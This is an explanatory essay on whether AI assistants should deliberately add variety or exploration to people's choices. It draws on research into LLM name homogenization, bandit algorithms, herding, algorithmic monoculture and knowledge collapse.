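# Should AI Assistants Deliberately Preserve Randomness and Exploration in Human Choices?

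## What would it mean for an AI assistant to preserve exploration?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that have learned statistical patterns from vast amounts of text. Many people now take advice from the same few models about their writing, work and private lives, so their choices may grow more alike, and fewer of them may try anything untested. Researchers call this loss of variety between people *homogenization*. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence for it in language, opinion and reasoning. Assistants could deliberately counter it by varying their suggestions, leaving some choices to chance, or withholding their top recommendation.

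Suppose a thousand expectant parents ask the same model for a baby name. Each gets a good suggestion that is easy to spell and goes with the surname, but many get the same one. The parents can't see the overlap because each sees only their own conversation. It becomes apparent five years later, when a teacher has several children named Elara in one class.

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that parents increasingly turn to language models for input on names. Tangermann's *New Parents Mocked for Letting ChatGPT Name Their Baby* describes a couple who asked ChatGPT for boys' names that go well with Winkler. The models also tend to favor a small set of names. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), four models wrote 20,000 stories, and the name Elias appeared in 26.5% of them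 and Elara in 13.1%. Laura Wattenberg, a naming expert quoted in Vice's *This Is the Perfect Baby Name According to AI*, calls Elara "an extremely rare name in the human world."

It is less clear whether baby names are following this pattern. Appellation Mountain's *Names in the News 12.21.25* (2025), a column on a naming blog, puts Elara just outside the American Top 1000 and says the name was already rising in use. The Government of British Columbia's *Elara* page lists ten newborns with the name in 2018 and eight in 2025. The example of the thousand parents is therefore hypothetical, though parts of it are real.

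Fiction gives a rough idea of the scale of the overlap. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) uses 44,782 stories from 20 models to calculate the chance that two characters picked at random share a name. Under ordinary prompting, that chance averaged 7.3%. At that rate, each of the thousand babies would share a name with about 73 others, as if the parents had chosen from about fourteen equally common names, a figure called the *effective number of options*. The true overlap would presumably be smaller because real parents mention their tastes and reject suggestions.

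### Exploration, randomness and two kinds of variety

*Exploration* means choosing an option partly to learn how good it is. Its opposite, *exploitation*, means choosing whatever looks best given what you already know. A couple is exploring if they call their newborn Elowen for two weeks before registering the name, to find out whether they tire of it. *Randomness* means letting chance settle the choice. If a couple draws one of eight finalists from a hat, they have used randomness, but they have explored only if somebody learns from how the name turns out.

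*Diversity between people* is how much the thousand people's choices differ from one another. *Breadth within a person* is how varied one person's choices are over time, such as the names a parent gives their children or the music someone plays in a year.

Any of these can change without the others changing. Smith, in *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, sent about 37,500 requests for a random first name to five versions of Claude. Every request involved a fresh random draw, but Claude Opus 4.5 answered the plainest request for a male name with "Marcus" 100 times out of 100, so the randomness produced no diversity. Mozo Quesada and colleagues built a method to reduce repeated names, and one version of it increases diversity without choosing randomly among the candidates. It counts the names already used, discards any set of candidates containing a name that has become too common, and picks the remaining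 set that the model rates most fitting.

The best evidence on the two kinds of variety comes from recommender systems, the software behind "customers who bought this also bought". *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, gives a toy example in which four users each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four to consume both A and B instead. This doubles the number of items each user consumes but halves the number consumed across the group.

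Their own experiment, on about 850,000 Spotify users in 2019, found the opposite. Half the users saw podcasts that a model had matched to their music listening, and the other half saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, sex and country. Personal matching narrowed what each listener played and made listeners differ more from one another. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed an experiment with 1.1 million customers of a North American retailer and found something closer to the toy example. Recommendations lowered the overall diversity of sales, even in some cases where individuals bought a wider range of products. Those shoppers explored kinds of product that were new to them, but similar shoppers explored the same ones.

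Whether AI reduces variety therefore depends on whose variety is meant, and a policy that raises one of the four quantities may have no effect on the one that matters.

### How a chatbot arrives at a name

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. Smith compares this to rolling fair dice to pick a name from a list, where the model sets how much of the list each name occupies.

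A setting called *temperature* makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose the model gives Elias 60%, Marcus 30% and Otto 10%. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, Elias rises to 78% and Otto falls to 2%. At 2, Elias falls to 47% and Otto rises to 19%. At 0, the software always picks the most likely name.

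Changing the temperature has little effect when one name has nearly all the probability. If "Marcus" had less than about 97% of the probability, the chance of getting it 100 times in a row would be less than one in twenty. The temperature setting also isn't always available. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) requested a temperature of 0 from 105 models, and 47 of them showed no change in how much their answers varied, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

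The probabilities come from training. A model first learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, in which they train it on example conversations and reward the answers that people or other models prefer. This tends to make typical answers more likely.

A parent who distrusts one model might ask three, but Parikh's results suggest that this adds less independent advice than it seems to. Asked to name a tree in one word, the 105 models answered "oak" 95% of the time, whereas 31% of American undergraduates in an older survey gave it as their first answer. The models seem to agree less on baby names. Blumer and colleagues had five models from four companies choose between pairs of names, and every model leaned towards the name more popular among babies born in 2020, picking it in 65 to 75% of comparisons. The five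 Claude models Smith tested each had different favourites. Still, models that favour the same options and make the same mistakes amount to one *shared adviser*, and *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) raises the concern that users may mistake their agreement for several independent opinions.

### Two measurements: embedding similarity and d

With names, one can count repeats. Essays, stories and business plans almost never repeat word for word, so researchers usually compare their *embeddings*. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If one treats each list as an arrow, the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

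A raw similarity score of 0.75 means little unless we know how similar people's answers to the same task are without AI. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found a typical similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. For example, a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief can score as similar because they share a subject, length and tone. Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, the level that an influential earlier study had treated as convergence.

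Embeddings also detect similarities in meaning that word counts miss. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that different models made similar points in different words. Answers from two different models were nearly as close in embedding similarity as repeated answers from one model, but their wording overlapped much less.

Experiments often report their results as a standardized effect size, *d*. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results typically spread around their average:

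d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If stories written with AI help have an average similarity of 0.75 to the other stories in their group, unaided stories average 0.70, and the standard deviation is 0.10, then d, the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, is 0.5. With bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen AI-assisted story would be more similar to its group than a randomly chosen unaided story about 64% of the time. The figure is 56% at d = 0.2 and 71% at d = 0.8. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But d measures how visible a difference is against ordinary variation and doesn't measure whether the difference matters. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the same gap of 0.05 would give a d of 2.5.

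### Why want variety at all?

There are at least four reasons, and they call for different remedies.

When two families would prefer different names, an assistant that suggests the same one to both serves at least one of them worse than it could. On Spotify, personalized recommendations increased the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9% compared with lists of popular podcasts. An assistant can address this by learning more about each person. Its suggestions would then differ between people as a by-product, without any randomness.

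Someone also has to try the untested options, because otherwise nobody can know how good they are. The simulations in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* show how advice can hinder this testing. A recommender that relies on past sales and ratings cannot suggest a product with little history, even one that customers would have rated well, so the product never acquires a history. Varied choices help only if the results reach someone who can use them.

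Shared errors are another danger. If three independent advisers are each wrong one time in ten, all three are wrong together one time in a thousand. If the three are really one adviser, they are wrong together one time in ten, so the second and third opinions provide no check on the first. With baby names, the worst outcome is a thousand families believing the same false etymology, but with medical or financial advice it could be much worse. Sourati and colleagues make the related point that groups solve problems better when their members think in different ways. Independence between advisers guards against shared errors, and a single model does not provide it by shuffling its suggestions.

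Finally, some goods, such as a quiet beach or a distinctive name, lose value when everyone picks them. *An Abundance of Katherines* (Blumer, Donahue and colleagues, 2024), a deliberately silly paper with a sound point, models parents who look up how common each name is now and choose the one closest to the rarity they want. If 20% of parents want a name that 10% of people have, they all choose the same name, and 20% of the next generation has it. If most parents want a rare name, the rarest name becomes the most common in the next generation.

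Asking a model for something unusual can also lead many people to the same answers. Appellation Mountain's *Names in the News 8.30.26* (2026) reports that a request for unique girls' names brought back two from the Top 100, Nova and Maeve. Smith tried telling the models to imagine every female name from every culture in history and pick one at random. Claude Sonnet 4.5's most common answer changed from Emma, at 8% of answers, to Amara, at 48%. Parents looking for an unusual name want to know which names other parents are getting, but they can't find that out from an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

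### What an assistant could do

An assistant that took these reasons seriously could do any of the following for the thousand parents:

- offer each of them a varied list of good names;
- give different parents different names;
- pick at random among names it judges about equally good;
- ask the parents for their own ideas before it suggests any;
- withhold its favourite.

The first two *add variety*, while the last two *hold back*, because the parent gets the answer the assistant judges best either late or never. The random pick fits neither group. It does the parent almost no harm if the names really are nearly equal, but if the assistant has misjudged and one was clearly better, some parents get a worse name for no benefit to themselves.

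AI assistants already offer several options at times. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, 132 of 750 requests for a metaphor about time produced several metaphors, mostly from 5 of the 15 models. A list gives each person more options to consider, but if a thousand parents all get the same ten baby names and most choose the first, the names will be hardly more diverse across families.

Giving different people different answers deals with that directly, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues' method does this for names. The model drafts several sets of names and attaches a probability p to each. The software multiplies p by e^(−λs), where s measures how heavily the names in the set have already been used and λ sets the weight given to s, and then draws a set at random in proportion to the results. With λ at zero, the draw depends only on the model's probabilities. As λ grows, sets with overused names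 become less likely to be drawn. The full method cut the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4%, and the names stayed about as natural as before. Fixed lists of banned names did much worse. Other names became overused in place of the banned ones, and the share of names found in civil registers fell by more than half.

The problem for a real assistant is that the count has to include everyone who asks. A model that sees only one conversation has no record of the seventy times it has already suggested Elara.

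Holding back doesn't require such memory, so it is easier to build, but it burdens the person asking. A parent who asks for a name and gets a question instead may come up with something better and more personal, or may switch to a different chatbot.

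## When does it pay to try something other than the best-looking option?

Trying an untested option usually requires some sacrifice now and is worthwhile only if somebody uses the result later. The case for exploration therefore depends largely on how many later choices the result can improve.

Suppose a visitor to a town can eat at one of two restaurants. Restaurant A is reliably decent, and a dinner there is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Restaurant B has just opened. It has a 40% chance of being excellent, with dinners worth 0.9, and a 60% chance of being bad, with dinners worth 0.2. The visitor can tell which it is after one meal. On average, a first dinner at B is worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, so somebody staying one night should eat at A.

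Somebody staying ten nights should start at B. The first dinner is worth 0.48 on average, but the visitor then knows which restaurant is better and can go there for the other nine nights. Each of those dinners is worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72 on average, so the whole stay is worth an average of 6.96, compared with 6.0 for ten dinners at A.

| Nights | Always A | Try B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
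| 2 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.96 |

The two plans tie over two nights, and trying B is better over three or more. Trying B makes the first dinner 0.12 worse on average (0.48 instead of 0.6). Each later dinner is then 0.12 better on average, because there is a 40% chance that B turns out to be 0.3 better.

A less promising option is worth trying only during a longer stay. If B had only a 10% chance of being excellent, the visitor would lose 0.33 on average at the trial dinner and gain only 0.03 at each later one, so it would take more than eleven later dinners to gain overall. Many untested options are probably like this, and a person with few choices left to make is right to ignore them.

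### The multi-armed bandit

In practice, one trial is rarely enough to judge an option, because a good restaurant can have a bad night. The standard model of this problem is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, which has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, the chooser picks one arm and receives a payoff that varies randomly around that arm's fixed average. The chooser doesn't know the averages and never sees the payoffs the other arms would have given.

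The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the amount lost by not knowing the best arm from the start:

R(T) = μ\* × T − (μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T))

Here μ\* is the average payoff of the best arm and μ(a₁) is the average payoff of the arm picked in round 1. A visitor who spends ten nights at A has a regret of 3 if B is excellent and 0 if B is bad, which averages 1.2. A visitor who tries B first has a regret of 0 if B is excellent and 0.4 if B is bad, which averages 0.24. The difference, 0.96, is the gain from trying B first.

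Always picking the arm that looks best so far, which computer scientists call a *greedy* strategy, can leave a chooser stuck on a worse arm. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated three arms that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If a greedy chooser starts with the 70% arm and it succeeds twice, its estimated success rate rises above the 50% that the chooser assumes for the untried arms. More trials bring the estimate towards 70%, which is still above 50%, so the chooser may never find out that both other arms are better.

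### Four ways to explore

Russo and colleagues give another example, in which option 1 has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, option 2 in 400 of 1,000, and option 3 in two of five. Option 1 looks best, and option 2 is almost certainly worse. Option 3 might be better than either, since five trials are too few to estimate its success rate reliably.

*Epsilon-greedy* choice picks the best-looking option most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks any option at random. If ε is 10%, it makes about 100 random picks over the next 1,000 rounds, and the roughly 33 that go to option 2 are nearly useless. Russo and colleagues note that the waste grows with the number of options, because the method never stops trying any of them.

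An *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, picks the option that would be best if each were as good as the evidence plausibly allows. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls the principle "optimism in the face of uncertainty". One common version, which Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, uses, adds a margin to each option's average:

upper bound = average so far + √(2 ln T / n)

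T is the total number of rounds, and n is the number of times the chooser has tried that option. With 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.74 for option 1 and 0.54 for option 2. Option 3's margin alone is 1.9, so the rule picks option 3 next. If option 3 keeps succeeding 40% of the time, its bound drops below 0.74 after about 160 trials, and the rule returns to option 1 without picking option 2 in the meantime.

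*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, chooses at random, weighted by the evidence. For each option, the chooser draws a random success rate from the range that the record makes plausible, then picks the option with the highest draw. In the example, this selects option 1 about 82% of the time, option 3 about 18% and option 2 almost never. These figures are also the probabilities that each option is the best, given the evidence so far.

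The *Gittins index* of an uncertain option is the smallest guaranteed payoff that would make you give up on that option. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, illustrate it with boxes that cost 1 to open. You already hold a prize of 10 and can keep only one prize. Box 1 contains 14 or nothing with equal probability. Box 2 contains 18 with a probability of one in five, and otherwise nothing. Box 1 has the better average and would be the better choice if you could open only one. But the index of box 1 is 12 and the index of box 2 is 13, so it is better to open box 2 first, and then box 1 if box 2 is empty. This order yields 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the reverse.

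The index also applies to the restaurants. Suppose that after each dinner there is a probability γ that the visitor will stay for another. The index of B is then (0.48 − 0.12γ) / (1 − 0.6γ). At γ = 0 it is 0.48, B's average. At γ = 0.5, when the visitor can expect two dinners, it is 0.6 and ties with A. At γ = 0.9, when they can expect ten, it is 0.81, so B would be worth trying even if A were considerably better than it is. Scully and Terenin show that always picking the highest index is optimal when the options are independent of one another and only the chosen one changes. In more complex problems it often still does well, but it is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

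Epsilon-greedy choice and Thompson sampling use chance, while UCB and the Gittins index need it only to break ties. Whether a method uses chance matters less than whether it directs its trials towards options that could still turn out best. According to *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), the regret of a well-tuned epsilon-greedy chooser after T rounds grows in proportion to T^(2/3), while for UCB and Thompson sampling it grows roughly with the square root of T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 against 1,000 after a million rounds. Epsilon-greedy choice can do better if the chooser knows in advance how far apart the options are, though people seldom know this before trying them. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a version that uses this knowledge to shrink ε at the right speed, so that regret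 grows only logarithmically.

Chance has one practical advantage for an adviser with many users. If a thousand people ask at once and the adviser has the same record for all of them, UCB gives everyone the same answer, while Thompson sampling would send about 820 to option 1 and 180 to option 3.

### A thousand people with one choice each

Now suppose a thousand visitors each stay for one night. If one of them tries B and tells the others, that person expects to lose 0.12 and each of the other 999 expects to gain 0.12. The group expects a total of about 720 instead of 600.

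But visitors who care only about their own dinner have no reason to try B. The first visitor compares 0.6 with 0.48 and eats at A, which reveals nothing about B, so every later visitor faces the same comparison. Even if they know that a trial would help the group, they would rather somebody else made it. People may behave differently in practice, but the incentive clearly favours too little exploration.

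Slivkins proves a more general version. Suppose people arrive one at a time, see all earlier results and choose what looks best for themselves. If the first option has the higher expected payoff, the probability that nobody ever tries the second is at least the difference between their expected payoffs, measured on a 0-to-1 scale. For the restaurants, that minimum is 12%, but the actual probability is 100% because A's quality is certain, so no disappointing dinner there can push anyone towards B. Publishing every review is therefore not enough to get the new restaurant tested.

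The theorem assumes that everybody wants the same thing. Slivkins notes that full disclosure can work well when people differ enough, although the proofs need strong assumptions. A visitor who loves spicy food might choose B for that reason, and the others would learn from the visit. Varied tastes therefore produce some exploration without anyone having to choose an option that looks worse to them, and a group loses this exploration when its tastes converge.

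An adviser who collects results can solve the problem with very few explorers. If one meal settles the question, one explorer is enough. Suppose instead that each dinner at B either succeeds (worth 1) or fails (worth 0), with a success rate of 90% if the restaurant is excellent and 20% if it is bad. The adviser could send ten people and recommend B to everyone else if at least six of them had a good meal. B would pass this test 99.8% of the time if it is excellent and 0.6% of the time if it is bad. On average, the ten explorers would lose a total of 1.2, while the other 990 visitors would gain a total of about 117.

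All of this requires the adviser to hear how the dinners went. If it sends ten people to B and never learns the outcome, it has randomized without exploring, and those people have lost 1.2 for nothing.

### Free-riding among people who choose repeatedly

People who will face the same choice many times have their own reason to explore, but they also have a reason to let someone else go first. Suppose two visitors each stay ten nights and tell each other everything they learn. Whoever tries B on the first night expects 6.96 from the whole stay, while the other can eat at A that night, hear the result and expect 7.08. Each would try B if alone, but together each prefers that the other goes first, and each loses 0.12 for every night they both wait.

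In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) analyse this problem for groups whose members can learn from one another's trials. Information becomes a public good, so people are tempted to *free-ride* by leaving the trials to others. Bolton and Harris also found an opposing *encouragement effect*. I have more reason to experiment now if a good result may lead you to experiment too, because I will then learn from your results.

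The two effects work in opposite directions, and the literature mostly finds that free-riding is stronger. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, summarise the earlier models as typically producing less experimentation than is best for the group. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, is more optimistic about innovators who build on each other's discoveries. In that model, shared knowledge speeds up further discovery, which makes exploring more attractive and can substantially reduce free-riding. But the encouragement effect doesn't apply to the thousand one-night visitors, because none of them will be there to benefit from anyone else's trial.

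### How an informed adviser can induce exploration

An adviser usually can't order anyone to eat at B, but it can decide what to tell people, and Kremer and colleagues show that this may be enough to get people to try B.

Their example has two options whose payoffs are fixed but unknown. The first option's payoff is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, so it averages 2. The second's is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5, so it averages 0. The first person takes the first option. If the adviser announces the result, the second person tries the second option only when that result was below 0, which happens one time in six.

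Suppose instead that the adviser doesn't reveal what the first option paid, and recommends the second whenever the first paid 1 or less. A person who hears that recommendation can infer that the first option paid between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. They expect the same from the second option, so they are willing to try it. The adviser has doubled the chance of a trial to one in three without lying.

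The adviser can go further with the third person, because a recommendation of the second option might now mean that somebody has already tried it and found it better. That possibility makes the advice worth following even if the adviser sometimes recommends the second option before anyone has tried it. The adviser can therefore ask the third person to try it first whenever the first option paid 3.23 or less, and the fourth person in all the remaining cases. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of people who have to explore stays below a fixed limit however large the crowd is, so the average loss per person shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows.

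The method works only if the first option might turn out worse than the second one's average. The restaurants don't meet this condition, because A is certainly worth 0.6 and B averages 0.48. If the second visitor knows that they are second, they know that nobody has tried B, so they ignore the recommendation. The third visitor and everyone after them can work this out too.

The result changes if people don't know their place in line, as is normal for someone asking a chatbot. Suppose the adviser sends the first visitor to B, then sends everyone else to whichever restaurant looks better after that visit. A visitor who is told "B" and is equally likely to be any of the thousand has only a 1 in 400 chance of being the first. Their expected dinner is worth about 0.90, so they should go. Before hearing the advice, each visitor expects 0.72 under this policy and 0.6 from an adviser that always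 recommends the better-looking restaurant. All thousand should therefore prefer the adviser that explores, although it may be unfair to the first visitor if B turns out to be bad.

Kremer and colleagues report that the president and co-founder of Waze admitted that the navigation app sometimes recommends a route because it lacks data on that route. The driver's phone then supplies the missing data for later drivers.

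These results assume that people know the adviser's policy, trust the adviser to follow it and calculate their chances correctly. Slivkins lists some ways real people might depart from these assumptions, such as disliking being singled out for a trial or refusing to follow a recommendation that comes without evidence. An assistant also can't withhold much information if users can look up the reviews.

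### Herding and the timing of information

The visitors so far had no opinions of their own about B. In many decisions people do have some private information, and they can lose it by copying each other.

Suppose each visitor has a hunch about which of two restaurants is better, and each hunch is right 70% of the time. Visitors see where earlier ones went but don't know their hunches, and they follow their own hunch when the evidence is tied. If the first two both choose the left-hand restaurant, the third should go there too, even if their own hunch favours the right-hand one, because two hunches outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after that, so their choices reveal nothing about their hunches and the crowd stops learning. About 16% of crowds settle on the worse restaurant this way, whereas a majority vote of a thousand hunches would almost never be wrong.

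Economists call this an *informational cascade*. Kremer and colleagues trace the literature to Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), and Banerjee published a related model of learning from others' actions the same year. A trusted adviser can start a cascade with the first person. If everyone believes the advice is right 90% of the time and their own hunch 70% of the time, everyone follows the advice and their choices reveal nothing about their hunches. Glazer, Kremer and Perry (2018) add in *Crowd Learning without Herding* that news about other people's choices can discourage people from investigating for themselves. The best policy in their model reveals some of this information and hides the rest.

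Fast communication can do harm even when people share their actual results. In the version where an excellent B succeeds 90% of the time, suppose everyone hears about each dinner at once. One adventurous visitor tries B. If the meal fails, the others lower their estimate of the chance that B is excellent from 40% to 8%, and nobody goes back. If the first meal succeeds but the second fails, the estimate is 27%, well short of the 57% needed to make B the better bet. An excellent restaurant would lose all its customers after one or two dinners 19% of the time. If ten people had tried it before anyone shared results, the group would have rejected it only 0.2% of the time.

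Slower communication helps when results are noisy, early bad luck can end the testing, and many people are still waiting to choose. In a group of ten, all ten would have eaten at B, for an average of 0.48, and nobody would be left to use the result. If a single meal settles the question, nine of the ten trials are wasted.

A recent model suggests that something similar holds when the go-between is an AI system. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, studies an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Some ways of weighting the AI's training data reliably improve what people learn across a broad range of situations, but only if the AI updates slowly enough. Several local systems, each trained on nearby or topic-specific data, improve learning in every environment the paper considers, and replacing them with one global system makes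 learning worse in at least one respect. These results come from a mathematical model, but they suggest that using one assistant for everyone has a drawback even if its average accuracy is high.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

If 1,000 people follow advice that is right 90% of the time, on average 100 of them will be wrong, whether they have a thousand independent advisers or share one. But the number who are wrong varies much more when they share one adviser.

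With independent advisers, the number of errors has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5, so it will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. If everyone asks one adviser the same question and gets the same answer, there are either no errors or 1,000, and the standard deviation is 300.

Even a small correlation between advisers' errors greatly increases the standard deviation. If the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is √(90 × (1 + 999ρ)). A correlation of only 0.1 gives about 95, ten times the figure for independent advisers. A handful of models that share training data and tendencies could easily have errors this correlated.

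The calculation applies to people who ask the same question. If a thousand people ask one model a thousand unrelated questions and its mistakes are unrelated too, the standard deviation is 9.5 again. The spread matters only if a thousand simultaneous errors are worse than ten separate batches of a hundred, as with an investment that everyone has to sell on the same day.

Shared errors are also harder to discover. With independent advisers, about 100 people get different advice from the rest, and comparing the outcomes can show who was right. Independent mistakes are an inefficient way to explore, but they do produce this information. If everyone follows the same adviser, there are no different choices to compare.

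Sharing an adviser can reduce the average quality of decisions even when the adviser is better than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan examine this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), where employers rank applicants using either their own judgement or a common algorithm. Suppose two firms, in random order, each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is any good. The algorithm ranks the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. Each firm's own judgement ranks the good applicant first 44% of the time, second 28% and third 28%.

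If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good applicant whenever the algorithm ranks that person first or second, which is 75% of the time. If both use their own judgement, the figure is 76.5%, because when the first firm makes a mistake, the second judges the remaining applicants independently. Each firm still does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off.

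The loss in this example is small, and it may be small in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most a hiring market can lose when firms follow advice selfishly, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the market it models. It leaves open how large the loss can be in other models. The worry about spread is better established because it follows from simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on how firms compete.

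### Could good advice make a society know less?

The advisers above influence which options people try. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) consider what happens if good advice also makes people study less, and so produce less of the knowledge everybody relies on.

Their model distinguishes general knowledge, such as how stocks and bonds work, from knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can bear. A good decision needs both, and each makes the other more useful. Someone who takes a finance course learns about both at once. Part of what they learn also adds to the knowledge other people share, but they ignore this benefit when deciding how hard to study.

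An AI agent that gives accurate personal recommendations replaces part of that effort. Each user is better off in the short run because they get a good decision for less work. But when people put in less effort, they add less new general knowledge to the common stock. A smaller stock makes studying less rewarding, so people study even less. If effort responds strongly enough to its rewards and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually shrinks to nothing, which Acemoglu and colleagues call *knowledge collapse*.

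In the model, long-run welfare generally peaks at some intermediate level of accuracy, so a regulator could raise welfare by deliberately making the recommendations less precise. The MIT Stone Center summarises the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, to let public knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. The policy is meant to keep people learning, and wouldn't necessarily make their choices more varied.

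*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the prediction depends on how strongly people cut their effort when AI helps them, which nobody has measured. It also objects that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge itself. That assumption is hard to maintain because, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge, AI already helps scientists design new proteins. In a version of their model where AI generates some knowledge without people, the collapse is only partial, though it can still occur as long as AI is an imperfect substitute for human effort. The critique also considers the proposed cap politically infeasible, which seems right, since every user would have to accept worse advice today for a benefit that mostly goes to other people later.

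The evidence so far supports the first step of the argument better than the last. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and Acemoglu and colleagues report a similar pattern on Wikipedia for topics that ChatGPT covers well. People evidently contribute less in some places where AI can answer instead. We can't tell from this how much new knowledge has been lost, because many of the questions people no longer post may already have been answered.

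Better pooling of what people learn is one remedy that the model supports and its critics accept. In the model, it raises welfare however accurate the AI is and makes collapse less likely. It also doesn't require giving anyone worse advice.

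## Do people explore too little without AI?

Preserving exploration would mean keeping it at roughly the level it was before people had AI assistants, but that level may be wrong. If people explored too little, an assistant should try to encourage more exploration, and if they explored too much, narrower choices could be an improvement. Studies of people without AI have mostly found too little exploration, at least among people who had settled on one option or were struggling to leave it.

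### Commuters during a Tube strike

A commuter makes the same journey hundreds of times a year, so the benefit of finding a better route soon outweighs the trouble of looking for one. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) studied a strike that forced many Londoners to try a different route. On 5 and 6 February 2014, 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations closed for at least part of the strike. All of them were open again on 7 February, so anyone who kept to a new route after that presumably preferred it.

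Larcom and colleagues tracked people through their Oyster cards, rechargeable payment cards that record where and when each journey starts and ends. They selected 18,113 commuters who travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal working day for four weeks and on at least one strike day. They compared those who changed their usual journey during the strike with those who didn't.

The clearest result concerns nearly 7,000 people who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. A week after it ended, those who had changed their journey during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely to be using a different start or end station than those who had not. About one in twenty of those who changed seem to have found a better route than their usual one.

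The true share may be lower, because people who changed their journey during the strike may have been more inclined to change it anyway. When Larcom and colleagues compared people whose usual station had closed with everyone else, the gap fell to 2.6 points. They prefer the larger figure because the second comparison misses people who normally change trains at a station that closed. Both figures come from the working paper. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017), the published version, reaches the same conclusion and covers nearly 100,000 commuters, according to Ormerod's *Mind the gap*.

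These commuters seem to have missed the better route partly because the Tube map distorts distances. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are 260 metres apart, yet many people pay for the 20-second ride between them. Commuters were generally more likely to change their journey if they used stations in areas where the map is more misleading.

On average, the commuters who deviated from their usual journey cut their travel time by about 1% relative to the others, or 20 seconds on a 32-minute trip. That saves 40 seconds a day, or about 11 hours over a thousand working days. The strike had added about nine minutes a day to their travel.

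Larcom and colleagues use these figures to test whether the commuters were right to stop looking. Under the standard theory of search, you should keep trying new options until the cost of the next trial exceeds the average improvement it could bring. A disappointing option counts as zero improvement, because you can go back to the old one. The researchers value the time saved at about £380, based on research into how commuting affects life satisfaction. Stopping would therefore have been rational only if trying another route for a single day cost more than £380, which they consider implausible.

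The argument still holds at a much lower value of time, since at £10 an hour the saving is worth about £110. The size of the saving is less certain. Estimates are as low as 0.5% when the affected group is defined in other ways. And if the one in twenty who switched account for all of the 20-second average saving, they saved an average of nearly seven minutes each way, which seems a lot for a daily commuter to have overlooked.

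Most of the commuters who tried another route went back to their old one. It was at least as good as the alternative they tried, so the trial was a small loss. The strike was still beneficial on average because the few who found a better route could use it for years, like the visitor who stays ten nights and tries the new restaurant first.

### Life decisions and a coin

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) asked whether people are also too cautious about changes that are harder to reverse than trying a new route to work, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship.

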